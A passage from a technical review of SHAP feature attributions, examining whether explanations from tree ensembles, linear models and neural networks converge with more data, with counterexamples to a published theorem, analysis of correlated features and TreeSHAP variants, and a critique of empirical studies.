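with SHAP values $a\,x_1$ and $b\,x_2$. A consistent tree ensemble approaches $f^*$. With independent features, SHAP divides each interaction equally, as Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, also derive, so the tree's values approach

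$$\phi_1=a\,x_1+\tfrac{c}{2}x_1x_2,\qquad \phi_2=b\,x_2+\tfrac{c}{2}x_1x_2.$$

Both features receive the same extra amount. It cancels when we compare them:

$$\phi_1-\phi_2=a\,x_1-b\,x_2.$$

The linear model has the same difference. Ranking by signed value, as the code in the paper's appendix does, therefore gives both models the same feature order for every input, however large $c$ is. Apart from ties, the Spearman correlation is always 1, even though the values never converge.

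Ranking by absolute value leaves some room for disagreement. The first feature comes first when $\phi_1^2>\phi_2^2$, and

$$\phi_1^2-\phi_2^2=(\phi_1-\phi_2)(\phi_1+\phi_2)=(a\,x_1-b\,x_2)\,f^*(x),$$

because the SHAP values add up to the score and the baseline is zero. For the linear model the last factor is $g(x)$ instead. The absolute order therefore differs only where the two scores have opposite signs.

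Here are the four possible inputs when each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, for $a=1$, $b=0.5$ and $c=1.2$:

| $x_1,\;x_2$ | Tree: $\phi_1,\;\phi_2$ | Linear: $\phi_1,\;\phi_2$ | Tree score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1.6, 1.1 | 1.0, 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| +1, −1 | 0.4, −1.1 | 1.0, −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| −1, +1 | −1.6, −0.1 | −1.0, 0.5 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| −1, −1 | −0.4, 0.1 | −1.0, −0.5 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

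In the last two rows, the second feature's attribution has opposite signs in the two models. These inputs make up half the population and are rank reversals under Lemma 4. Yet the features have the same order in both models there, by signed and by absolute value. The order changes only in the second row, by absolute value, where no attribution changes sign.

If the label depends on whether the score is above zero, the models give the second row different labels, so a comparison restricted to equal labels would exclude it. The remaining inputs have the same ranking in both models, so the interaction causes no rank disagreement in that comparison. It can cause disagreement with a different threshold. For example, if a bank rejects only applicants with scores above 1, both models would approve the applicant in the second row, but the main factor would differ between them.

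The example does not depend heavily on the features being independent. A formula that Liu and colleagues derive for a similar function implies that, under the interventional rule, a correlation between the features subtracts the same constant from both attributions. If the features are jointly normal, the linear model still leaves out the product, and the signed order again never changes.

### The constant cannot be universal

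Even where interactions do change rankings, the bound $1-c\,|\alpha_{ij}|$, where $c$ is the constant in Lemma 4, has the wrong form. If a bank multiplies its risk scores by 100, every $\alpha_{ij}$ becomes 100 times larger but no ranking changes. With a fixed $c$, a large enough rescaling would push the bound below −1, the lowest possible correlation. In the appendix, part of $c$ depends on the covariance of the two features, so $c$ is not universal there either. A usable bound has to compare the interaction with the other attributions.

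The fourth claim, that more interaction never reduces the gap, fails too. Thackshanaramana argues that an additional interaction adds rank reversals and removes none. But interactions can offset each other. Take the three-feature loan score

$$f^*=x_1+0.5x_2+1.2x_3+x_1x_2,$$

with independent features of +1 or −1. Averaged over the eight kinds of applicant, the signed Spearman correlation between the tree's limiting explanation and the linear model's is 0.875. Now add $x_1x_3+x_2x_3$, which triples the total interaction strength. The linear model's limit stays the same, but the correlation rises to 1 for all eight kinds. For the applicant with all three problems, for instance, the tree's attributions go from (1.5, 1.0, 1.2) to (2.0, 1.5, 2.2), which is again the linear model's order.

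The paper's main text also connects this claim to the number of features, because the number of pairwise interactions trees can represent grows with $d^2$. But the limiting explanations depend on the interactions that $f^*$ contains. With enough data, a tree ensemble fits the others as zero, even if it could represent a thousand of them.

The third claim is true in the limit, where every split leads to the same two functions, but it adds nothing to the second claim there. At a finite sample size, one split may give a larger gap than another, so the expected gap given a particular split generally differs from the overall average.

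### Which pairs are still prediction-equivalent?

All the correlations in the theorem are averages over pairs of models that give the same labels on a whole dataset. Such pairs become rare as the dataset grows. If two models disagree on 5% of inputs, the probability that they agree on 200 random test points is

$$0.95^{200}\approx 0.00004.$$

If two models disagree on 5% of inputs, the probability that they agree on all of 1,000 independently drawn points is about $5\times10^{-23}$. To have an even chance of agreeing on all of 10,000 points, they can disagree on at most 0.007% of inputs.

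In the three-feature loan example with a single interaction, the limiting tree and linear models give different labels to two of the eight kinds of applicant. On a large dataset, no tree-linear pair is prediction-equivalent, so the mean correlation between their attributions is undefined because there are no pairs to average.

Two consistent tree ensembles can have the same problem. Suppose the share of inputs on which their labels differ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and is 1% for 10,000 training rows. On a test set of the same size, we should expect 100 disagreements. With a hundred times more training and test data, the share falls to 0.1%, but the expected number of disagreements rises to 1,000. Perfect agreement on the whole test set therefore becomes less likely as the data grows.

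The theorem still covers some cases under this definition. In the original fever-and-cough clinic, for example, the tree and the linear model flag exactly the same patients although their scores never match. But the theorem then covers only interactions that change the scores but change almost no one's label. This class is much narrower than the one the paper describes when it says interactions occur in "virtually every real tabular dataset with correlated features".

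The experiments avoid the problem by requiring the models to agree only on the label of the instance being explained. The averages are then well defined at any sample size, as long as the models agree on some inputs. But the result also depends on which inputs are chosen. In the two-feature example, that choice determines whether one finds any disagreement by absolute rank.

### Curves and neural networks

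The squared-feature example, $x_1^2+0.5x_2$ with standard normal features, has a nonzero gap even though its $f^*$ is additive, which contradicts the paper's first condition for a zero gap. The rankings disagree as well as the values. By signed value, the linear model and the tree ensemble put the two features in opposite orders for about 39% of inputs. With two features, the rank correlation for each input is either 1 or −1, so the average over inputs is about 0.23. Together with the counterexample to Lemma 4, this shows that an interaction is neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting rank disagreement between a linear model and a tree ensemble.

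The second condition, equal closures, rules out a lasting gap in the values if both learners converge to the best approximation in their closure. Unequal closures do not guarantee a gap, even when $f^*$ contains an interaction, because the gap depends on how each family approximates the particular $f^*$. For example, linear models and generalized additive models have different closures, but for $f^*=x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ with independent mean-zero features, both approach $x_1+x_2$ and end up with the same explanations.

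Thackshanaramana extends the theorem to neural networks by treating them as a third family whose attributions permanently differ from those of trees. This conflicts with the paper's own condition. Large neural networks and large tree ensembles can both approximate practically any $f^*$, including its interactions, so their closures are the same and the theorem predicts no lasting gap between them. The paper applies the condition to pairs of neural networks with the same architecture and concludes that any disagreement must come from training, and the same reasoning applies to a neural network and a tree ensemble.

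Because real models have a fixed size, a small network and a small ensemble do have different closures, and their explanations may differ at any sample size. A larger model can fix this, since a large enough neural network can learn the interaction, whereas a linear model in the original features cannot learn it at any size. If experiments find that trees and neural networks disagree, the cause must be something the theorem does not describe, such as limited data, limited capacity, imperfect training or the way the comparison handles correlated features and ties.

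### A version that holds

Assume the features are independent and both explanations use interventional SHAP on the same output scale. Let the two learners approach limiting functions $f_A$ and $f_B$ as the training sample grows. Their SHAP values then keep disagreeing, on average over inputs, if and only if $f_A-f_B$ is not constant. For a consistent tree ensemble and a linear model fitted by least squares, the disagreement persists exactly when the true regression function $f^*$ is not linear.

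For rankings, the condition is stricter. Leaving ties aside, the signed rankings keep disagreeing if and only if, for a positive share of the inputs under comparison, some pair of features $i$ and $k$ satisfies

$$\bigl[\phi_i(f_A)-\phi_k(f_A)\bigr]\,\bigl[\phi_i(f_B)-\phi_k(f_B)\bigr]<0.$$

An interaction by itself never reverses the order of two features that both take part in it, because they receive equal shares. It can reverse the order of a participating feature and an outside one if the share moves the participating feature's attribution toward the other's and is larger than the gap between them.

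With continuous features, some inputs usually have two attributions close enough for even a weak interaction to reverse their order. In the three-feature loan score with standard normal features and an interaction of $0.1\,x_1x_2$, the signed order differs between the tree ensemble and the linear model for about 1.5% of applicants, and the limiting average correlation is about 0.992. For weak interactions, this share is roughly proportional to the interaction coefficient, as in Lemma 4, but the constant of proportionality depends on the other coefficients and on how the features are distributed. Adding rows does not remove this disagreement, but the disagreement is far too small to explain a tree-linear correlation below 0.5.

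## Correlated features as a second source of lasting disagreement

Interactions and nonlinear effects cause lasting disagreement between explanations because the models approach different functions on real data. Correlated features can cause it even when two models give every real person the same score.

### A copied feature

Suppose a loan dataset contains each applicant's annual income, $x_1$, and monthly income, $x_2$, both rescaled to mean zero and variance one, which makes the two columns identical. One bank's model outputs $x_1$ and another's outputs $x_2$. The models give the same output for every possible applicant, so more data cannot distinguish them.

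For an applicant with $x_1=x_2=2$, both models give a score of 2. Interventional SHAP gives (2, 0) for the first model and (0, 2) for the second, because it evaluates the models on artificial applicants whose annual and monthly incomes don't match. Averaged over all applicants, the squared distance between the two explanations is 2 at every sample size.

Conditional SHAP gives (1, 1) for both models. Each income figure determines the other, so $v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=v(\{1,2\})=2$. The feature that comes first receives the full value of 2, and each feature comes first in half of the orders. The convergence proof for the conditional rule implied this agreement, since it only requires that the scores match on real data.

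The model a bank ends up with depends on the training procedure. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution when a column appears twice. Ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients, gives both columns the same coefficient. Splitting on either column improves a tree equally, so the software's tie-breaking rule picks one. A ridge regression and a tree ensemble can therefore have different interventional explanations however much data they are trained on, even if $f^*$ is a straight line in income with no interactions.

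Retraining might not reveal the problem. Caraker and colleagues point out that XGBoost is deterministic if it doesn't randomly sample rows or columns, and 50 such models with different seeds all produced the same ranking. The arbitrary choice would show up only if the data, the column order or the software changed.

The attributions agree under the conditional rule, but the rule also gives monthly income half the credit in the first bank's model, which doesn't use it. Body mass index got credit in the mortality model in much the same way.

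Adding a redundant column can also change conditional rankings. Suppose the score is $x_1+0.8x_3$, where $x_1$ is annual income and $x_3$ is an independent third feature, and both are 1 for an applicant. The attributions are 1 for annual income and 0.8 for the third feature. If the dataset also includes monthly income, each income column gets 0.5 and the third feature still gets 0.8, so it now ranks first although the model hasn't changed.

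### Combinations that never occur

Exact copies are an extreme case of a wider problem. Data provide no information about combinations of features that never occur. Suppose applicants fall into three groups of equal size. Older applicants with short job tenure have a risk score of 20, older applicants with long tenure have a score of 10, and young applicants, who all have short tenure, have a score of 30.

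Three models can fit these groups perfectly and still differ on the missing combination, a young applicant with long tenure. A linear model adds up the two effects and gives 20. A tree that splits on tenure first gives 10, because everyone with long tenure in the training data is older and has a score of 10. A tree that splits on age first gives 30 for the corresponding reason. For a young applicant with short tenure, the SHAP values are:

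| Model | Score for the missing combination | Interventional: age, tenure | Conditional: age, tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 6.7, 3.3 | 7.5, 2.5 |
| Tree, tenure first | 10 | 5.0, 5.0 | 7.5, 2.5 |
| Tree, age first | 30 | 8.3, 1.7 | 7.5, 2.5 |

Trees can disagree with each other as well as with linear models. Both possible first splits reduce the squared error by the same amount, so chance variation in the sample decides which one a greedy tree uses. Two trees trained on separate samples can therefore have different interventional explanations, however large the samples are.

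Whether this difference matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. The two trees would make very different predictions for a young applicant with long tenure if one ever applied, but this is irrelevant to someone who wants to know what drives risk among actual applicants.

### Path-dependent TreeSHAP and the order of splits

The two trees in the last example give different outputs for some inputs. But path-dependent TreeSHAP attributions can depend on the order of the splits even when the outputs are identical, as with the fever-and-cough tree. In an example by Liu and colleagues, the order even changes the sign of an attribution.

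Their two features can each be low or high. Both are low for 20% of the data and both are high for 60%, and each of the two mixed combinations makes up 10%. The output is 10 if the features match and −5 if they don't, so the average is 7. One tree splits on $x_1$ first and the other on $x_2$. At a point where both features are low, the output is 10, and the attributions have to add up to 3:

| Rule | SHAP, $x_1$ | SHAP, $x_2$ |
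|---|---|---|
| Interventional, either tree | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Path-dependent, $x_1$ first | 4.25 | −1.25 |
| Path-dependent, $x_2$ first | −1.25 | 4.25 |

The error comes from the branch weights. When only $x_1$ is known, the first tree follows the branch for low $x_1$. Two thirds of the rows in that branch have a low $x_2$, so the algorithm computes $\tfrac23\cdot10+\tfrac13\cdot(-5)=5$. The interventional rule uses the overall share of rows with a low $x_2$, 30%, and gets $0.3\cdot10+0.7\cdot(-5)=-0.5$. More background data makes the share within the branch a more exact estimate of two thirds, so the path-dependent value converges to 4.25 instead of 1.5.

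Liu and colleagues also simulated this with XGBoost models for two features with a correlation of 0.3. Adding background rows did not reduce the error of the path-dependent values. With eight features and pairwise correlations of 0.7, the path-dependent method did noticeably worse. Even without correlation, it was less accurate than the interventional method, because each split on a known feature leaves fewer rows for estimating the later weights.

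In 33 of 96 real datasets, the path-dependent approximation of the importance of the main terms in an XGBoost model's functional decomposition differed by more than 30% from the estimate that used all background rows. Estimates from only 50 background rows differed by that much in 18 datasets, and estimates from 100 rows did so in 9. On these datasets, a small background sample was usually a less serious problem than the path-dependent rule.

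Training may produce either of two trees that compute the same function but yield different attributions, because neither tree is clearly better. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* gives an example in which the two trees' first splits are almost equally good, leaving weighted variances of 0.160 and 0.158. For 27% of the data, both trees output 1, against an average of 1.74. The path-dependent attributions there are −0.49 and −0.25 for one tree and −0.29 and −0.45 for the other, so the main reason for the low output depends on which tree the algorithm built.

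An ensemble can reduce the problem. SHAP values add up across trees, so in a random forest where half the trees split on $x_1$ first and half on $x_2$, the values in Liu and colleagues' example average to the correct value, 1.5. The errors cancel here because the two features have symmetric roles, but in general they may not. Two tree ensembles that both approach $f^*$ can therefore still disagree under the path-dependent rule, however many training rows they have.

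### Strong correlation slows convergence without stopping it

Real features are rarely exact copies of each other. If two features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, each row of data contains a little information about their separate effects.

Linear regression shows how much more data this takes. Let two standardized features have correlation $r$, and let the noise have variance one. With $n$ rows, the variances of the difference and the sum of the two estimated coefficients are

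$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_1-\hat\beta_2)=\frac{2}{n(1-r)},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_1+\hat\beta_2)=\frac{2}{n(1+r)}.$$

The difference is hard to estimate because only people for whom the two features differ provide information about it, and with a high correlation the features barely differ. A standard error of 0.05 for the difference takes $n=800/(1-r)$ rows:

| Correlation | Rows needed | Standard error of the sum at that size |
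|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 16,000 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 80,000 | 0.004 |
| 0.999 | 800,000 | 0.001 |

At a correlation of 0.95, one needs 20 times as many rows as with uncorrelated features. By then the sum is known six times more precisely than the difference. Because the features move together, the sum largely determines the predictions, while the difference determines how interventional SHAP divides the credit. Two models can therefore make nearly identical predictions long before their explanations agree.

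The conditional rule avoids this slowdown. For two such regressions trained on separate samples of $n$ rows, the average squared distance between their interventional explanations is $4/(n(1-r^2))$. The mean squared difference between their predictions for real people is only $4/n$, whatever the correlation. If the conditional expectations are exact, the average squared distance between their conditional explanations is also at most $4/n$. With 800 rows and a correlation of 0.95, the interventional figure is 0.051 and the conditional one is at most 0.005.

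Tree ensembles show a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost on 5,000 rows and compared the effect of one feature in the fitted model with its effect in $f^*$. The two effects differed more at a feature correlation of 0.7 than at 0.3, even though the researchers estimated the effect in the fitted model accurately in both cases.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker and colleagues argue that for correlated features the problem is not merely slow convergence. They call their theorem the Attribution Impossibility: no global ranking of such features can be faithful to every model, stable and complete at once. It uses three definitions:

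- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the larger attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for all models under consideration.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

The theorem also assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, one model gives $j$ a larger attribution than $k$ and another does the reverse.

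To prove this, suppose a ranking is both complete and stable. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two features first, say $j$. Because it is stable, it puts $j$ first for every model, including the one in which $k$ has the larger attribution, so it is not faithful for that model.

They checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step. The core theorem depends only on the Rashomon property. Some of their other results need further axioms about how models behave, and Lean can confirm that a result follows from these axioms but not that XGBoost satisfies them:

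| Result | Axioms used |
|---|---|
| No ranking is faithful, stable and complete | None beyond the Rashomon property |
| The same result derived for boosted trees | 4 |
| Formula for how unequally boosting treats correlated features | 9 |
| Convergence of attributions averaged over many models | 16 |

The formalization did improve the axioms. Lean exposed two contradictions in the original set, both of which had survived informal review.

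The formula for boosting rests on the idea that the first feature the model uses absorbs the signal that it shares with the other. Only a share $1-\rho^2$ of the signal is then left for the second feature, where $\rho$ is their correlation. If attributions are proportional to the number of splits on each feature, the first feature's attribution exceeds the second's by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

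Caraker and colleagues compared this with the split counts of XGBoost models trained on 2,000 rows:

| | $\rho=0.3$ | $\rho=0.9$ | $\rho=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Measured, depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Measured, depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Measured, depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Measured, depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

At high correlations, the measured ratios are far smaller than the formula predicts, and they depend much less on the correlation. A version with a fitted constant works better for trees with one split. The assumption that attributions are proportional to the number of splits is also rough, since the attribution per split varied across features by 35% for one-split trees and by about 66% for deeper ones.

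The formula can describe a boosted model with a limited number of trees, but not the limit of a consistent learner. It doesn't include the number of training rows, but that doesn't mean boosted models remain unequal forever. Suppose $f^*=x_1+x_2$, with two standardized features that have the same distribution. Their mean absolute interventional SHAP values are equal in $f^*$, so a boosted model's ratio must approach 1 if the model is consistent and the data cover all combinations well enough.

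For lasso regression, which penalizes the absolute size of coefficients, they give an infinite ratio at any positive correlation because they assume lasso keeps only one feature from each correlated group. With enough data, this is wrong for two features with equal effects. Lasso keeps both and gives them equal coefficients in the limit, as long as their correlation is below 1 and the penalty is not large enough to remove both.

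### Equally important features as the sample grows

The core theorem holds despite these objections, but it does not show how far apart the attributions are. Any difference between two features counts, however small.

Return to the regression with a correlation of 0.95. For standardized features with positive coefficients, the order of the mean absolute interventional SHAP values is the order of the coefficients. If the true effects are equal, each feature comes first in half of all samples, so two models trained on separate samples disagree about the order half the time. If one effect is larger by 0.1, the disagreement disappears as the sample grows:

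| Training rows | Standard deviation of the difference | Models disagree on order, equal effects | Models disagree on order, effects 0.1 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.22 | 50% | 44% |
| 16,000 | 0.05 | 50% | 4% |
| 80,000 | 0.02 | 50% | under 0.01% |

In the column for equal effects, the order of the two features stays random at every finite sample size, while the difference between their attributions shrinks toward zero. Perfect estimates of a unique $f^*$ would give both features exactly the same attribution, so neither would rank higher. Caraker and colleagues write that the ranking of symmetric features is a coin flip "even with infinite data and perfect estimates," but when $f^*$ is unique, this is true only for finite samples.

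Their analysis of the linear model leads to the same conclusion, since both orders of the two features occur in the Rashomon set for any tolerance $\epsilon$ above zero. By the same calculation, with unit noise and half the squared error as the loss, the two coefficients can differ by at most $2\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\rho)}$. At a correlation of 0.95, this bound is 0.89 for a tolerance of 0.01 and 0.09 for a tolerance of 0.0001. More data that brings the trained models closer to the optimum therefore makes the disagreement smaller, but the models can still rank the two features in opposite orders.

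Such swaps hardly affect Spearman correlation. If two models differ only in the order of two adjacent features out of 20, the correlation is 0.998. If they order five equally important features at random, the average correlation is 0.985. Ties therefore can't explain correlations below 0.5 unless they involve a large share of the features, which may happen when many irrelevant features have near-zero attributions. But if the tied features are at the top of the list, the reason a rejected applicant receives can change with every retraining.

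The theorem also applies to conditional SHAP if the two features have equal causal effects and symmetric causal roles. Exact copies, such as annual and monthly income, are an exception. Conditional SHAP gives them the same attribution in every model, so neither ever ranks strictly above the other and the Rashomon property fails.

If the effects differ, enough data can settle the order, but the simulations don't establish how large the difference has to be. At a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, Caraker and colleagues report in one table that the order flips 48% of the time, and in another that it never flips.

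### How often correlated features change places

To see how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if more than 10% of its models deviated from the majority order for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

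They describe 68% as a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models often misses a pair whose true rate is near 10%. But the criterion produces false alarms, since one flagged pair is enough to count a dataset. By their power calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% gets flagged 7.5% of the time. A dataset with 30 such pairs would have a 90% chance of at least one flag if the pairs were independent. This probably explains part of the difference between small and large datasets. The criterion also ignores whether the features in a pair matter to the predictions.

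Two highly correlated features can still have a stable ranking if one contributes much more than the other. In Lending Club loan data, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributes about three times as much. In a breast cancer dataset with 569 patients, two measures of tumor size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance. They changed places at a rate of 48% across 50 models, close to the maximum of 50%.

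In the breast cancer result, the two attributions are close only when averaged over the models, at 0.940 and 0.901, a difference of 4%. Caraker and colleagues estimate that this average difference is about 0.15 times the standard deviation of the difference across models, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.26. In a typical single model, one measure therefore gets substantially more credit than the other. Part of this variation arises because each seed also used a different split into training and test data.

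The survey can't show whether such differences shrink with more data, because it used each dataset at only one size, with at most 10,000 rows. The regression calculation suggests they should shrink, but slowly. At a correlation of 0.98, estimating the difference between two coefficients equally precisely takes 50 times as many rows as it would if the features were uncorrelated.

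## What experiments have found

The theory predicts that some pairs of models will come to agree as the training sample grows and others will not. To test this, one would train models from different families on increasingly large samples and compare their explanations at each size. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. Researchers have instead enlarged the training sample for a few selected models, compared families at a single sample size, or retrained one type of model many times.

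### Enlarging the training sample

Poiret and colleagues came closest to the full experiment. For each of five public datasets, they tried 17 types of classifier, from logistic regression to XGBoost, and kept the three configurations that performed best in cross-validation on the training data. They then trained these three models on the first 16, 32, 64 and so on rows of the training set, up to the full set. At each size they retuned the models, trained each one ten times with a different tenth of the rows left out, and computed SHAP values on a separate test set.

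They compared each explanation to a "consensus", the mean absolute SHAP values of all three models at the largest sample size. For each dataset, they computed the Spearman correlation between sample size and similarity to the consensus, using their weighted cosine similarity. They also measured how similar the ten versions of a single model were to each other. In the table, an asterisk marks correlations significant at the 5% level after their correction for multiple tests.

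| Dataset | Rows | Three best models | Size and similarity to consensus | Size and similarity between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 18,876 | CatBoost, gradient boosting, AdaBoost | 0.77* | 0.89* |
| Framingham | 4,240 | Naive Bayes, quadratic and linear discriminant analysis | 0.88* | 0.41 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Gaussian process, extra trees, naive Bayes | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Diabetes | 768 | Support vector machine, extra trees, Gaussian process | 0.86* | 0.46 |
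| Student | 100 | XGBoost, CatBoost, decision tree | −0.10 | 0.30 |

Similarity to the consensus rose with sample size on COMPAS, Framingham and Diabetes. With fewer than 128 rows, explanations varied so much between versions of the same model that Poiret and colleagues consider them unreliable.

The two exceptions have simple explanations. The Student data are so easy that CatBoost classified every test case correctly, and agreement was high from the start. On German Credit, the models learned almost nothing, with Matthews correlations between −0.07 and 0.02, where 0 is random guessing. Models without predictive skill are not approaching $f^*$, so this dataset cannot test convergence.

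The second analysis gives weaker support. Poiret and colleagues describe the correlations for COMPAS, Diabetes and Framingham as significant, but only the COMPAS correlation remains significant after their own correction. Any two versions of a model also share eight ninths of their training rows, so they probably differ less than models trained on independent samples would.

### Which models Poiret and colleagues compared

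None of the five datasets provides a useful comparison between a linear model and a tree ensemble. On COMPAS, all three models are boosted tree ensembles, and on Diabetes, all three are flexible nonlinear models. Even the COMPAS models may not converge to the same limit with more data, because AdaBoost by default combines single-split trees, which makes its score additive, while CatBoost's trees can represent interactions.

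The most relevant comparison is between linear and quadratic discriminant analysis on Framingham, a heart disease dataset. The linear method produces log-odds that are linear in the features, while the quadratic method adds squares and products of pairs of features. Both assume that the features are normally distributed within each class, which yes-or-no features cannot be. As the data grow, the two models should generally approach different functions, so their explanations should keep disagreeing. Yet Framingham has the highest correlation in the consensus column.

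The high correlation doesn't contradict the theory, because a rank correlation measures how consistently agreement rises with sample size, not how high it gets. If similarity rose with every increase in sample size, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 overall, the correlation would still be 1.

Using the models' own average as the reference also makes convergence look more complete. Suppose three models each give all the credit to a different feature. Their similarity to each other is 0, but each has a similarity of 0.58 to the consensus. If small samples add noise to these explanations, more data can bring every model closer to the consensus while their similarity to each other stays at 0. The smaller samples are also part of the full sample, and each model's explanation from the full sample makes up a third of the consensus. A model trained on half the rows should therefore resemble the consensus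 more than one trained on an eighth, whether or not the three models agree.

Poiret and colleagues themselves found incomplete convergence on the Student data, where some models "remained stuck within their respective basins" instead of approaching the consensus. They also list the absence of neural networks as a limitation.

### More data for a single family

Hinns, Fan and colleagues varied the sample size only for random forests in *An Initial Study of Machine Learning Underspecification using Feature Attribution*. Their toy example shows how more data can rule out explanations. The data are strings of five bits, each string labeled positive or negative. In the first eight strings, the second, third and fifth bits are copies of one another, and each predicts the label perfectly. Four more strings, such as 10111 with a negative label, break this pattern and leave only the second bit as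 a perfect predictor.

They then took subsets of increasing size from four public datasets with 1,461 to 9,623 rows. For each size, they trained 100 random forests and calculated the average Kendall correlation between the forests' global SHAP rankings. Agreement and accuracy both rose with sample size on all four datasets and then leveled off. On a fifth dataset, which combines COVID-19 infection numbers and control measures from 12 UK regions, agreement also rose as the sample grew from 100 to 3,500 rows.

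The plateau could mean that some disagreement remains even within one family, but it could also come from how Hinns and colleagues computed the rankings. Their formula adds up signed SHAP values over the whole dataset, so a feature's positive and negative contributions cancel. With independent features and the interventional rule, the expected total is zero for every feature, however important it is. The ranking of these totals can therefore stay unstable even after the SHAP values have converged.

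The effect of a larger background sample can look like the effect of more training data. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, explained a neural network that predicts death in intensive care, drawing 100 random background samples at each of several sizes. When the background sample grew from 100 to 1,000 rows, the variance of the SHAP values for age, summed over all patients, fell from 153 to 11. The rankings also became more stable, and at every background size they were most stable for the most and least important features. The training data did not change. If researchers let the background sample grow along with the training sample, some of the convergence could come from the larger background sample. Poiret and colleagues do not report which background rows they used.

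### Comparing families at one sample size

Thackshanaramana compared model families on a much larger scale, using 24 datasets of 208 to 45,211 rows and three random seeds. For each dataset and seed, Thackshanaramana trained XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a random forest and a logistic regression with default settings. The comparisons used only test instances for which all five models predicted the same label, which was true of 68.3% of instances on average. Each of these instances gives ten pairs of models, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

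| Pairs | Comparisons | Mean Spearman correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and tree | 56,106 | 0.676 | 0.245 |
| Tree and linear | 37,404 | 0.415 | 0.318 |

The gap of 0.26 was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets and almost the same for all three seeds. It also did not depend on the choice of linear model. Six linear models with different loss functions and penalties had average correlations of 0.76 to 0.83 with each other and 0.39 to 0.47 with the tree models.

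The lottery rate, the share of pairs with a correlation below 0.5, was 35.4% overall. It ranged from 12.3% for a banknote dataset with 4 features to 61.4% for a text dataset with 856. The overall rate also depends on the mix of models. Each instance contributes six tree-tree pairs and four tree-linear pairs, and the rate was 55.6% among the tree-linear pairs, which implies roughly 22% among the tree-tree pairs.

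At least one of the top three features also differed in 76.8% of all pairs, and 8.0% of pairs had no top-three feature in common. At least one differed in 87.6% of tree-linear pairs, and the same arithmetic as before implies about 70% for tree-tree pairs. By this measure, the difference between tree-linear and tree-tree pairs is much smaller than the Spearman correlations suggest. An applicant given three reasons based on one tree ensemble would usually get a different list from another.

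Attributions also differed among the tree models. Those of the three boosted ensembles correlated at 0.71 to 0.73 with each other but only 0.59 to 0.61 with those of the random forest. This drop of about 0.12 is almost half as large as the gap between trees and linear models. Random forests and boosted trees can both represent interactions, so the theorem about interactions does not explain the drop.

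Logistic regression was also less accurate, averaging 79.2% compared to 81.8–82.7% for the tree models. This fits the idea that linear models miss part of $f^*$, but it also means that some of the disagreement might disappear if one compared only equally accurate models.

The study never varied the number of training rows. Its datasets differ in size but also in features, noise and interactions, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of more data. Thackshanaramana reports that agreement falls as the number of features rises, with a tree-linear correlation of only 0.287 on datasets with more than 50 features, and attributes this to interactions. Long lists of near-zero attributions would also lower agreement, because they have no stable order.

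### The same-split test

Thackshanaramana considers a smaller experiment the paper's central result. On 20 datasets, it compared XGBoost with logistic regression trained on identical data, and XGBoost models that differed only in their random seed. Attributions from the XGBoost models had a correlation of 1.000, with a standard deviation of 0.000. Between XGBoost and logistic regression, the mean correlation was 0.369, and 61.9% of correlations were below 0.5. The paper concludes that the entire gap comes from the model family, and lists the result as evidence that the gap persists with unlimited data.

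However, the agreement is probably perfect only because XGBoost doesn't randomly sample rows or columns by default, so the seed changes nothing, as in the 50-seed test by Caraker and colleagues. The 1.000 shows that the software is reproducible, but not how well two different tree ensembles agree.

A better comparison is between XGBoost and LightGBM, which had a correlation of 0.734 in the main study. With that baseline, the gap is about 0.37 instead of 0.63. This is still large, so the test supports a difference between XGBoost and logistic regression at these sample sizes, but it provides no evidence about larger ones.

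### Two explainers and two output scales

Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. KernelSHAP is a general method that estimates SHAP values from a sample of feature subsets, here 1,000 per explanation. Each pairing of a tree model with logistic regression therefore differs in the explainer as well as the model.

KernelSHAP's random sampling is only a minor problem. Repeated runs on the same input had a variance of 0.007, compared to 0.145 between models. But the text dataset has 856 features, so 1,000 subsets are barely more than one per feature, and the estimates there may be much noisier than average.

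The value functions may also differ. KernelSHAP uses the interventional rule, while TreeSHAP defaults to the path-dependent one unless it is given a background dataset, which the paper doesn't mention. Running both explainers on the same tree ensemble would be a simple control, but the paper doesn't report one.

The attributions may also have been on different output scales. KernelSHAP explains whatever function the user passes to it, which for a classifier is often the predicted probability. If the study used probabilities there and kept the SHAP library's defaults for the trees (log-odds for boosted classifiers, probabilities for random forests), then every comparison of a boosted ensemble with logistic regression was between log-odds and probabilities.

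The scale is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Under the same settings, the random forest and logistic regression would both be explained in probabilities, yet their correlation of 0.398 was the lowest of the ten pairs. The scale might explain part of the difference between the random forest and the boosted ensembles.

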